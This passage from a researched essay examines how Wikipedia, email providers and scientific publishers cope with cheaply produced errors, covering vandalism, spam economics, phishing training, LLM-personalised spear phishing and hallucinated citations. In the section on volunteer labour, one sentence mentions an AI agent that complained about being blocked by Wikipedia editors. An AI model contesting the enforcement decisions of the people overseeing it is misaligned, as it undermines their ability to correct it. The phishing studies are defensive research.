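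That concession later became the usual advice, which is to read the article for background and then check its sources. Students were already doing the first part. In a 2010 paper, Alison Head and Michael Eisenberg reported that over half of the American college students they surveyed often used Wikipedia for coursework, typically near the start of their research. Teachers could easily enforce a rule against citing Wikipedia because they could see the citations. It is harder to know whether students read the sources, and studies haven't established how many false claims the advice kept out of their work.

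Educators had warned people about Wikipedia, but some teachers later had students improve its articles as coursework. Wiki Education supports such courses and other training, and its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the organisation brings in about 19% of all new active editors on the English Wikipedia.

### The cost to newcomers

Wikipedia needed those recruits. The number of active editors on the English edition fell from a peak of more than 51,000 in 2007 to about 31,000 by the summer of 2013. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) attributes much of the problem to the site's defences. As Wikipedia grew, its volunteers became quicker to reject contributions and relied more on automated tools to do so, and the paper identifies both changes as key causes of the fall in the proportion of newcomers who stayed. Wikipedia's rules had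 also become harder to change, especially for newer editors.

ClueBot NG can discourage new editors even with a very low error rate. It doesn't revert people on an approved list or those with many edits and few warnings. Its mistakes therefore fall mostly on beginners, who may see their first contribution disappear within seconds and receive a vandalism warning. The bot's page advises them to redo the edit, remove the warning and not get upset. An experienced editor might not mind, but a first-time editor could reasonably conclude that they aren't welcome.

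It is hard to prove that reverts caused the decline in editing. Editing might have declined anyway once volunteers had written the obvious articles, and other websites were competing for their time. But even a partial effect is part of the residual harm, and it is easy to overlook because, in a study of repair times, a faster revert would count as an improvement even if it drove away someone who would have fixed a hundred other pages.

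### Cheap repairs and the people who make them

Stack Overflow's moderators had trouble because a chatbot could write a bad answer faster than an expert could check it. Ordinary vandalism on Wikipedia, by contrast, is easier to undo than to commit, because a vandal has to open a page and change it, while a patroller can restore the saved version with one click. This discourages vandals and keeps their changes from lasting long.

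Reverting an edit takes one click, but only after somebody has recognised the problem. A patroller can recognise an obscenity in a second but may need an hour in a library to establish that a minor war never took place. That difference explains much of why plausible falsehoods outlasted crude ones, and one-click reversal doesn't reduce it.

The public history helps somewhat with recognition, because editors can see who wrote a suspicious passage and what else that person has done. It also lets outsiders check the reviewers' work, if the record is accurate. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's AI company launched in 2025, relies on the chatbot Grok to review suggested edits. Lawfare reports that Grokipedia's log isn't entirely reliable, and that users could see a "rejected" message on a suggestion that Grok had accepted.

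All readers share one copy of a Wikipedia article, so a single repair protects them all, as a change to Google's ranking does. But the repair doesn't correct copies outside the site. The mirror sites kept the claim about Seigenthaler, and the book that listed Jar'Edo Wens didn't change when editors deleted the article. An LLM trained on an article before its repair may also retain the error.

Containing vandalism depended on unpaid volunteers willing to do dull work. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge an average edit, as Priedhorsky and colleagues assumed, checking every edit once would have taken more than 2,300 hours a day at the spring 2007 rate of editing. Bots reduce that burden, but volunteers built the bots, labelled examples for them and dealt with the vandalism they missed. Volunteers now also enforce rules against AI-written articles, and The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts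 how they had to deal with an AI agent that complained about being blocked.

Wikipedia has always found its volunteers among its readers, and it is losing readers. The Signpost (2026) cites an estimate that monthly visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. A Wikimedia official quoted by FlowingData (2025) said human page views had recently fallen by about 8% in a year, and partly blamed search engines that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's own material. The Signpost's writer doubts that AI summaries are the main cause and suspects a broader change in how younger people look for information. Either way, people who get Wikipedia's facts elsewhere don't see the edit button, so fewer of them are likely to become editors who find hoaxes like the Bicholim conflict.

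## How email spam was filtered and where fraud persisted

Fixing an error in a Wikipedia article protects every later reader, but nobody can correct an email for everyone who received it. A defence must therefore block the message before it arrives or rely on the recipient's judgment. In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, predicted that technology would soon block spam, telling an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved."

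CBS News' *Gates*, a report on the talk, describes three methods he had in mind. A sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a human could solve, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that was easy for a few messages but impractical for millions. Gates had the most faith in the third method, in which recipients would set a price for email from strangers and collect it if the message turned out to be spam.

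### Spam sent and spam seen

By early 2006 the payment idea had been abandoned and few companies had adopted systems for verifying senders, according to CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*. The security company MX Logic classed 77% of email as spam in 2004 and 68% in 2005. A few years later Microsoft put the figure at 97%, according to Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*.

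One analyst told CRN that Gates had still been right, because filters had made spam manageable. A Microsoft spokesman had interpreted the forecast similarly in 2004, saying spam would become "almost an afterthought" (Datamation, *Gates predicts death of spam*). But the 2006 blog post *What happened to the promised spam solution* complains that its writer's inbox had, if anything, got worse.

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing the amount of spam sent with the amount people see. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, classed 44.99% of email sent worldwide in 2025 as spam, but Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

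Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how much spam reaches a Gmail inbox. Of 1,000 emails sent, about 450 would be spam and 550 genuine. If the filter stops 99.9% of the spam, one spam message gets through for about every 1,200 genuine ones. The true ratio could be much worse, because the two companies don't count the same mail and outsiders can't check Google's number. Even if the filter does stop 99.9%, about 14 million spam emails would get through each day, since Gmail blocks nearly 10 million a minute.

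Gates was roughly right about how much spam people would have to read, but he was wrong that it would disappear and mostly wrong about the method for reducing it.

### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

Early filters used hand-written rules, such as blocking any message that began "Dear Friend". In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) argued that programmers should instead derive the rules from the mail itself, using a Bayesian filter, which relies on Bayes' rule of probability.

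1. Collect a pile of spam and a pile of genuine mail. Graham had about 4,000 messages in each.
2. For every word, count how often it occurs per message in each pile.
3. Turn the two rates into a probability that a message containing the word is spam. This is the spam rate divided by the sum of the spam rate and twice the genuine rate.
4. When a new message arrives, pick the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5.
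5. Combine them into one probability, and treat the message as spam if the result is above 0.9.

For two words with probabilities *p* and *q*, the combined probability is:

**pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))**

In Graham's mail, a message containing "investment" had a probability of about 0.86 of being spam, and one containing "shortest" about 0.05. If the filter scored a message on these two words alone, it would multiply the spam probabilities (0.86 × 0.05 = 0.043) and the non-spam probabilities (0.14 × 0.95 = 0.133). It would then divide the first product by the sum of both, 0.043 ÷ 0.176, to get 24%, and the message would go to the inbox. If the message also contained "promotion", which had a spam probability of 0.99, the products would become 0.0426 and 0.0013. The result would rise to 97%, and the filter would treat the message as spam.

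The formula treats each word as separate evidence even though some words tend to appear together, which pushes most scores close to 0 or 1. Even so, Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and wrongly blocked none, although he tested it only on his own mail. It did well partly because it had picked up his vocabulary, since he wrote a lot about the programming language Lisp and spammers didn't.

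Graham doubled the rate for genuine mail in step 3 because he thought losing a real email was about ten times as bad as seeing a spam email. He also noticed that the risk of losing real email grows as filters improve, because people stop checking the junk folder. Nobody then records the harm when a message such as a job offer is lost.

Spammers responded to word-counting filters by adding random text and by sending words as images. Graham had expected them to adapt, but thought they could beat the filters only by making their messages indistinguishable from a person's ordinary mail. He expected that to ruin their business, because an advertisement disguised so well would sell little.

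### Judging the sender

Mail servers can also reject a message because of where it comes from. Shared blocklists record the internet addresses of machines that have sent spam, and servers check the sender's address against the list before accepting mail. One victim's report then protects everyone who uses the list. Spammers got around the lists with botnets, which sent spam from thousands of hijacked home computers. Blocklist operators later listed whole ranges of home connections that didn't need to run a mail server.

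Sender authentication is meant to catch forged addresses, which were easy to produce because the original email system let anyone write anything in the "From" line. Under the SPF standard, a domain owner, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. DMARC ties these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the domain owner specify what should happen to mail that fails them.

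Senders eventually adopted Gates's idea of proving who sent a message, but years late and under pressure from the largest mail providers. According to Leave Me Alone, an email-cleaning service, Google now requires bulk senders to authenticate their mail and offer one-click unsubscribing, and recommends that they keep spam complaints below 0.1% and avoid reaching 0.3%. But authentication proves only which domain sent a message, so a scammer can register a domain that looks like a bank's and send authenticated mail from it.

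The large providers' main advantage is how much evidence they hold. A year after Gates's forecast, Microsoft was running more than 100,000 Hotmail "trap" accounts to attract spam, as InternetNews' *Gates Wants to Can Spam* reports. Users add examples when they press the "report spam" button. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, an LLM trained on spam and phishing blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports a day.

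In a working paper, Reiley and Rao (2012) observe that fighting spam costs big providers less per user, which helped concentrate email in a few companies. Those companies now decide, in effect, whose mail is delivered.

### Why small improvements hurt spammers

A spammer's profit depends on five quantities:

**Profit = messages × share delivered × share that buys × margin − cost**

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a large botnet, and changed the links in some of its pharmacy advertisements to lead to an imitation shop that took no money. They counted anyone who tried to check out as a buyer. Almost 350 million emails over 26 days produced 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million messages, according to Marginal Revolution's *The economics of spam* (2008).

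Kanich and colleagues estimated that the whole network took in about $7,000 a day. They had seen only about 1.5% of its messages, as postconflicted's *value of spam* (2008) points out, so their part of the campaign would have earned about $105 a day. That is just under $100 a sale and about $8 per million emails.

Hiring someone to send the spam would have cost more than the $8 of revenue that a million emails brought in. dotat.at's *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million* quotes a price of $20 to $50 per million emails, from a few years later. A botnet's owners could send their own spam more cheaply, but Kanich and colleagues suspected that even their margins were thin. If so, even an imperfect filter could make their spam unprofitable. Suppose a million emails cost the owners $5 to send and, generously, that all $8 of revenue is margin before sending costs. They make $3.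 If filters then stop half of the messages that used to get through, revenue falls to $4 and the owners lose $1 per million emails.

Payment was another weak point for spammers. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and traced the banks that handled the money. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, processed payments for 95% of product spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). Spammers could replace a blocked web address in minutes, but changing banks was expensive and they rarely did it. The researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard refuse to settle payments to known spammers, according to Discover's *How to stop spammers*. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

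Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) reports that global email traffic fell by a third when one big spammer went offline in 2009, yet spammers were still sending about 100 billion emails a day in 2012.

All this effort kept spam tolerable, but it was still expensive for society. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $1 for every $100 society lost. Rao and Reiley add that the cost would have been much higher without private spending on anti-spam technology. This large residual harm fell on people who mostly thought of spam as a solved problem.

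### What phishing training taught

The analyst who considered spam solved in 2006 made an exception for phishing, in which a scammer poses as a trusted sender to obtain a password or money. Filters miss some of these messages, so employers have tried to train their staff, usually by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. It also set its mail filter to let the fake emails through, so the trial measured how staff did without that protection.

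Trained employees clicked less often, by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The subject of the email made far more difference.

| Subject of the fake email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked (lowest and highest group) |
|---|---|---|
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.0%–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7%–7.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4%–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9%–32.0% |

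About 10% of staff clicked on a fake email in the first month, but 56% had clicked on at least one by the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided seven fake emails and fell for the last one. An attacker who keeps trying will therefore get into most organisations, even if the average employee is careful most of the time.

The lessons may have failed because few staff read them through. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, but people who finished a plain web page of advice showed no such improvement, which suggests that the interactive exercise taught something. The organisation's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference, as people who had taken it within the past month clicked as often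 as people who were overdue for it.

Earlier trials of phishing training were no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), which followed 14,000 employees for 15 months, the trained group did worse than the untrained one. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training could make employees overconfident. The training produced a small improvement, but Ho and colleagues point out that emails that only warned staff of the consequences worked as well.

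None of this proves that people can't learn to recognise phishing. A page that someone closes after ten seconds is hardly comparable to six school lessons on lateral reading, and nobody ran the same test on the same workforce in 2003. Some clicks were reasonable, because an employee who ignored every message about vacation policy would miss real ones. But years of using email had not made these people reliable without a filter, since nearly a third of the control group still clicked the most tempting message.

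Employees were more useful when they reported suspicious mail. *Phishing in Organizations* also tested a button for doing this and found that pooling the reports detected phishing effectively with little extra work. Only a few people need to notice a scam if the organisation can then remove it from everyone else's inbox.

### Fraud losses

Fraud has grown while inboxes have become cleaner. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime, 26% more than in 2024. Victims reported $17.8 million in 2001, though far fewer people were online then or knew where to complain. Many victims still don't report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate, cited in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), is seven times the FBI's total.

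Business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a boss or supplier and asks for a payment, accounted for $3.05 billion in losses. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about it, so the average loss was about $123,000. Pharmacy spammers had thin margins, but a fraudster who can earn that much from one email would still make large profits if filters halved the number of messages that get through.

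Most of the losses came from other kinds of fraud, however. Investment scams took $8.6 billion, and criminals running the cryptocurrency versions usually contact people through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps. The FBI's totals are therefore a poor measure of how well email filters work. But they suggest that fraudsters can avoid a good filter by using other channels, where their targets have to rely on their own judgment.

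Fraudsters also get around the banks by taking payment in cryptocurrency, which no card company can refuse to settle. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half of all losses.

The FBI counted AI separately for the first time in 2025 and attributed $893 million in losses to complaints that mentioned it, about 4% of the total. The share was only 1% for business email compromise. These numbers are probably too low because, as the FBI also thinks, many victims don't realise that software wrote the message.

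### AI-written phishing

Experiments can measure what an LLM adds to phishing because the researchers know who wrote each email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 101 people divided into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient, 54% for emails from a fully automated AI system, and 56% when a person checked the AI's work. These rates are rough because each group had only about 25 people, but the gap between the control group and the others is too large to be due to chance.

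In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 7,741 people at a university. Their software searched the web for each email address, then used an LLM to write a short profile of its owner and an email to match. These emails were clicked by 10.0% of recipients, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing and 24.2% for emails the researchers personalised by hand. The software used fairly small models that ran on the researchers' own hardware, so a criminal with a stronger model could probably get closer to the click rate of the hand-personalised emails.

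Staff clicked on generic phishing slightly less often than in the university's 2024 exercises, when 5% to 7% clicked. Czybik and colleagues think staff may have become better at spotting it, though more of them may have been on vacation. Any improvement in spotting generic phishing didn't protect them from the new kind.

A smaller study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), suggests why. Readers found AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they were and the more credible the sender seemed. People look for signs that a message was meant for them, and an LLM can now put those signs in every email a scammer sends.

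Czybik and colleagues spent about 3 cents personalising each email, or $30,000 per million. That is at least 600 times the old price of bulk spam, and far more than the $8 per million that a pharmacy campaign earned. But the average loss from one business email compromise would pay for about four million such emails. Although AI has barely changed the economics of pharmacy spam, it has made fraud that used to take hours of research cheap enough to try on whole organisations.

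The university's commercial filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails that the researchers exposed it to. Graham described this kind of failure in 2002, when he wrote that a filter can miss spam that looks like ordinary mail. He thought the disguise would spoil the sales pitch, but phishing requires only a click or a reply, not a sale.

Filters can still use evidence other than the wording. Czybik and colleagues say the pattern in their sender names would have exposed the campaign once someone noticed it, and real attackers also reuse domains and links. Bulk spam remains easier to catch even when an LLM writes it, and much of the spam that security companies now intercept appears to be AI-written. Google's users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. The drop is encouraging, but people report only the scams they recognise,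 so more convincing scams could also lower the number.

Because some people will always click, Czybik and colleagues emphasize limiting the damage most. A stolen password is much less useful if staff need a second proof of identity to log in, and a thief who gets in can open fewer files if each account has access only to those its owner needs. These measures work no matter how well the email is written.

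### When people stop using the tool

Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups that began in 1980, had a spam problem before most people had email. In April 1994 two American lawyers advertised their immigration services in thousands of its groups. Volunteers wrote programs to cancel such posts, and readers set up personal lists of authors to ignore. But no company ran Usenet. Each server's operator decided which cancellations to accept, and vandals could forge cancellations. Many users left for websites where a moderator could delete a post for everyone. When Google stopped carrying new Usenet posts in 2024, it cited spam as one reason.

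Spam was one cause, but websites were also easier to use and could show pictures. Email was also open to anyone, and its users also had tools for ignoring what they didn't want, but it had large providers that could reject a message on behalf of hundreds of millions of people.

Telephone users have kept their phones but answer fewer calls. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, eight in ten Americans said they generally didn't answer calls from unknown numbers. This protects them from robocalls, which are automated calls that play a recorded message, but it can also make them miss a hospital's call about test results. During the pandemic, unanswered calls made it harder for health workers to reach people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Ignoring unknown callers means fewer people fall for scams, but it also makes the phone less useful, so it is only partly adaptation. Arguments that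 people always cope also tend to omit cases like Usenet.

### Why filtering worked on bulk mail

Spam was vulnerable to filtering because it was repetitive and barely profitable. Spammers had to send the same offer to millions of people, which gave providers many examples to learn from, and they needed so many deliveries that losing half could put them out of business. Pooling reports seems to have mattered more than the choice of formula. Graham's filter was clever, but each user had to train it, whereas a provider could use some people's reports to protect others who had never reported anything.

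Defences have done much less to stop targeted fraud, which is more varied and more profitable than bulk spam. Scammers have a strong reason to keep changing their methods, and recipients have become little better, if at all, at resisting them.

Hallucinations also lack the weaknesses of bulk spam. A hallucination that never recurs in the same words gives a company few examples to learn from. Making hallucinations less profitable won't stop them, because nobody loses money when one fails to convince.

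## Whether checking keeps pace when errors are cheap

Stack Overflow's volunteers fell behind because a chatbot could write an answer faster than an expert could check one. Science ought to cope better, because journals have editors and expert reviewers, and a claim about earlier work usually comes with a reference that anyone can look up. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is an unusually clear error, so researchers can count how many get published.

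### Invented references in 2.5 million papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Most of the papers were preprints, which are posted online before peer review, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a random tenth of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed journal papers.

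Their software searched for each title in two large catalogues of academic work and found 95.1%. An LLM then set aside references to non-academic sources and helped correct titles the software had misread, which left 1.54% without a match. The researchers searched Google Scholar for the rest.

A reference that fails all these steps may still be real, for example if it comes from a small journal that nobody has indexed. Such failures happened before ChatGPT, at a fairly stable rate until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that rate as a baseline and attributed only the excess to LLMs. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 references had no match in 2021 and 14 had none in 2025 (invented numbers). They would estimate that four of the 14 were hallucinated, but could not identify which ones.

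| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Almost two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, so peer review had not kept invented references out of journals.

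The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause was AI search tools and research assistants, which compile citations automatically. Fields and individual papers whose abstracts show more signs of LLM writing also have more invented references. This correlation doesn't prove that LLMs caused the rise, but any other explanation would have to account for it.

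Fake references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references had no match grew by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which up to a tenth had no match grew by 3.6 points. This makes checking more work, because a moderator can reject a paper full of fakes after looking up two or three references but may have to look up all forty to find a single fake among them.

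Authors are often poorly placed to notice invented references in their own papers. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than senior authors on comparable papers, and someone new to a field is less likely to be suspicious of an unfamiliar title. By 2025, these senior authors had roughly caught up in the number of papers they produced.

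### Two weak filters in a row

ArXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists, but they do reject papers that seem poor in other ways. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that invented references were several times as common in them as in accepted ones. Moderation therefore removed some invented references by accident, but an estimated 78.8% still got through.

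The researchers located the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. Those versions still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references.

If authors submitted papers containing 1,000 invented references to a preprint server, and it let them through at arXiv's rate, 788 of the references would appear online. If journals then published all of those papers and missed fakes at the rate found for bioRxiv, 672 would reach the published record. A third check as weak as the journals' would leave 573.

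These numbers are only an illustration of how little two weak filters achieve together, because the 78.8% comes from arXiv and the 85.3% from biology preprints that journals later published. Many preprints never reach a journal, and journals in physics or computing may be more or less careful than those in biology.

Choosing a higher-impact journal offers limited protection against invented references. The top tenth of biomedical journals by impact had markedly fewer of them and the bottom tenth had markedly more, but there was no clear pattern among the rest.

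ArXiv has been rejecting a rapidly growing share of submissions since late 2022, so its moderators are catching more bad papers than before. But the rate of invented references in accepted papers kept rising over the same period. In August 2025, errors were growing faster than arXiv's checkers could remove them.

### How far the counts agree

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, ran a checking program on 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight publication venues in AI and computer security. The program flagged 2,530 citations, and the researchers, checking by hand, judged 739 of them invalid. These appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The share of papers affected averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

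The earlier average includes years before ChatGPT. Since long before chatbots, researchers have copied references from one another without opening the originals, so a mistake in one paper can turn up in many others.

Sixteen people took about a month to check the 2,530 flagged citations, and seven in ten were false alarms. The same researchers had 13 LLMs generate 375,440 citations, of which 14% to 95% were invented, depending on the model. A chatbot with web search would probably invent a smaller share today, but checking citations clearly took more effort than generating them.

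Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and received 94 usable responses. Among authors, 41.5% admitted copying ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't inspect references thoroughly. This changes how the failure bears on the argument from scale, because most reviewers weren't checking whether references existed, so there was no working check for easily produced errors to overwhelm. Reviewers had little reason to check when authors rarely cited nonexistent papers.

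More recent counts show the problem still growing. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated citations. The share of papers containing a fabricated citation rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The second count is small and comes from only seven publications, but the researchers verified each case conservatively.

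Estimates of how common fabricated references are vary widely. The papers in the *Lancet* study had about 50 references each, and an affected paper had between one and two fakes. That works out at roughly one fabricated reference in 16,000 for 2025. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is one in 370, more than 40 times as high.

Part of the gap must come from differences in method. Topaz and colleagues counted individual fabrications, so their count misses any that the search didn't find. The estimate from excess unmatched references could also reflect other changes, such as authors citing more new work that the catalogues haven't indexed yet. Zhao and colleagues think their own figure is probably too low, because they accept any reference whose title roughly matches a real one. Nature's *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?* (2026) describes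 an analysis suggesting that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain invalid AI-generated references, though the company that helped with the analysis sells screening tools to publishers. The rise since 2023 is well established, but the figure of 146,932 is much less certain.

The harm each fake reference does is also hard to estimate. A reader who tries to look one up finds nothing and loses a few minutes. The harm is greater when the paper's argument depends on the nonexistent source, or when another author copies the reference.

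### Making authors check

In May 2026 arXiv said it would ban authors for a year if they submitted unchecked LLM output. According to CERN Courier (2026), a suspicious writing style isn't enough, and moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a non-existent paper or a leftover note from the chatbot telling the author to fill in the real numbers. ArXiv already required first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established author, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports.

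Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Enforcement at that scale may not be necessary, because a penalty can work without catching most offenders if it persuades authors to check their own references, which is far easier for them than for arXiv. ArXiv papers average about 30 references. If each takes two minutes to look up, an author needs an hour, while moderators would need an hour for every submission. An author who considers a year's ban as bad as losing 100 hours of work should check the references once the risk of a ban exceeds 1%.

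This calculation holds only if authors know about the rule and have something to lose. Zhao and colleagues found that about a third of the senior authors behind invented references on arXiv had no earlier publications. A ban may worry them less than it would someone with a laboratory and a reputation, although a newcomer who needs a first paper to get a job may worry more.

Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, considers today's citation checks difficult and error-prone. He would rather change how authors produce documents, so that it is harder for AI to insert a fake reference and publishers can easily confirm that a reference is real. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this would be avoidance rather than defence. Many journals and software makers would have to agree on a method, and the change would not help with papers already in print.

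Zhao and colleagues' data end before arXiv announced its penalty, so they can't show whether it works.

### AI text on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's defences against vandalism, such as ClueBot NG, rely heavily on signs of bad writing or bad intentions. But people who paste in a chatbot's answer usually mean well, and the text is tidy, serious and full of footnotes.

Wiki Education is an organisation that brings students to Wikipedia as editors. In summer 2025 it used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check all 3,078 articles that people in its programmes had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before ChatGPT's release. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

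They had expected to find made-up sources, but only 7% of the articles had any. The rest cited real, relevant publications. But more than two thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning that a sentence cited a source that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Such a sentence may still be true, but confirming it requires another source.

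Nearly all of these articles would have passed a catalogue search for titles. Most patrollers would have passed them too, since the edits looked acceptable on a quick review. The editor who added a sentence spent a few seconds on it, but a checker has to find the source, read the relevant part and compare it with the article. Staff took far longer to clean up the articles than the editors probably took to create them, and one-click reverts save very little of this time.

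The same problem may well affect scientific papers. Zhao and colleagues think real references that don't support the claims they are cited for are more common than invented references and harder to detect.

### From case-by-case checks to presumptive removal

Wikipedia's volunteers began organising against AI text in 2023, when they founded WikiProject AI Cleanup. *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects* says that editors rejected a ban that year as too harsh, because AI helped them work faster. It also cites Miguel García, a former Wikimedia member from Spain, who said in 2024 that AI-written articles had peaked at ChatGPT's launch and then stabilised. However, Wiki Education's figures suggest that its own students' use of AI text kept growing until spring 2025.

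In August 2025 Wikipedia editors agreed on a faster way to delete AI-written articles. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that deleting an article normally takes a week of discussion, but an administrator could now remove one at once if it was plainly a chatbot's unchecked work. One sign was text meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your article about…". An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* explained the change by saying that bogus text that can be produced quickly is a problem if editors can't delete it just as quickly.

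Leftover chatbot phrases, like obscenities, are easy to recognise and appear only in the most careless edits. Anyone who reads the text once before posting it will remove them. According to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, editors therefore collected subtler signs, including curly quotation marks and promotional words such as "breathtaking", but under the deletion rule, they should not rely on these alone.

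Under a November 2025 guideline quoted by Willison (2025), Wikipedia editors were not supposed to use LLMs to write new articles from scratch, but the guideline did not cover additions to existing articles. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Adair (2026) reports that many editors saw this guideline as a placeholder, and on 20 March 2026 they replaced it with a ban on using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content. The news round-up *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) lists two exceptions. Editors may use LLMs for basic copyedits to their own writing if they review the changes, and for translating articles from other Wikipedias under separate rules.

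Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a person can, even one using an LLM. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that editors were "being overwhelmed" by reports of LLM problems.

By June 2026 Wikipedia also had a guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, that deals more directly with the work of checking. It allows volunteers to undo a series of edits without reviewing each one if they have established that the editor has a history of using AI. The editor must also be blocked for AI use, be inactive, or have admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or other editors must reach a consensus that removal is appropriate. The edits must match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely AI-written. If that editor was an article's only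 significant author, an administrator can delete the article after five days unless somebody objects.

Under presumptive removal, anyone can restore the deleted text, but they must first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it. This moves the slow work of checking from the person who doubts the text to the person who wants to keep it. Wikipedia did something similar for biographies of living people after the Seigenthaler hoax. Presumptive removal goes further because it will sometimes delete accurate paragraphs that nobody has time to check, and those losses are part of the residual harm.

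In August 2026, editors widened fast deletion to cover all "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added more technical signs of AI writing (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026, *Again and Again*). English Wikipedia had therefore made or extended five rules on AI text in about a year, which is quick for a site whose decision-making many of its own members find slow. In The Signpost, a Dutch editor named Lodewijk argues that large Wikipedias can add rules for new problems but find it very hard to rethink old ones. The AI rules fit that description, since most extend existing procedures for deletion and removal.

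### Evidence that the rules work

The best evidence again comes from Wiki Education, which began responding to AI text a few months before most of Wikipedia's rules existed. From the second half of 2025, it ran participants' edits through Pangram almost immediately and emailed anyone whose text was flagged. Staff removed flagged text from live articles and allowed it back only if the participant showed that the sources supported it.

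Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the share of student text that Pangram flagged as AI-generated peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10%. Most of the text still being flagged was in drafts and exercises. In autumn 2025, 5% of participants had AI text flagged in a live article, compared with the roughly 25% that Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend.

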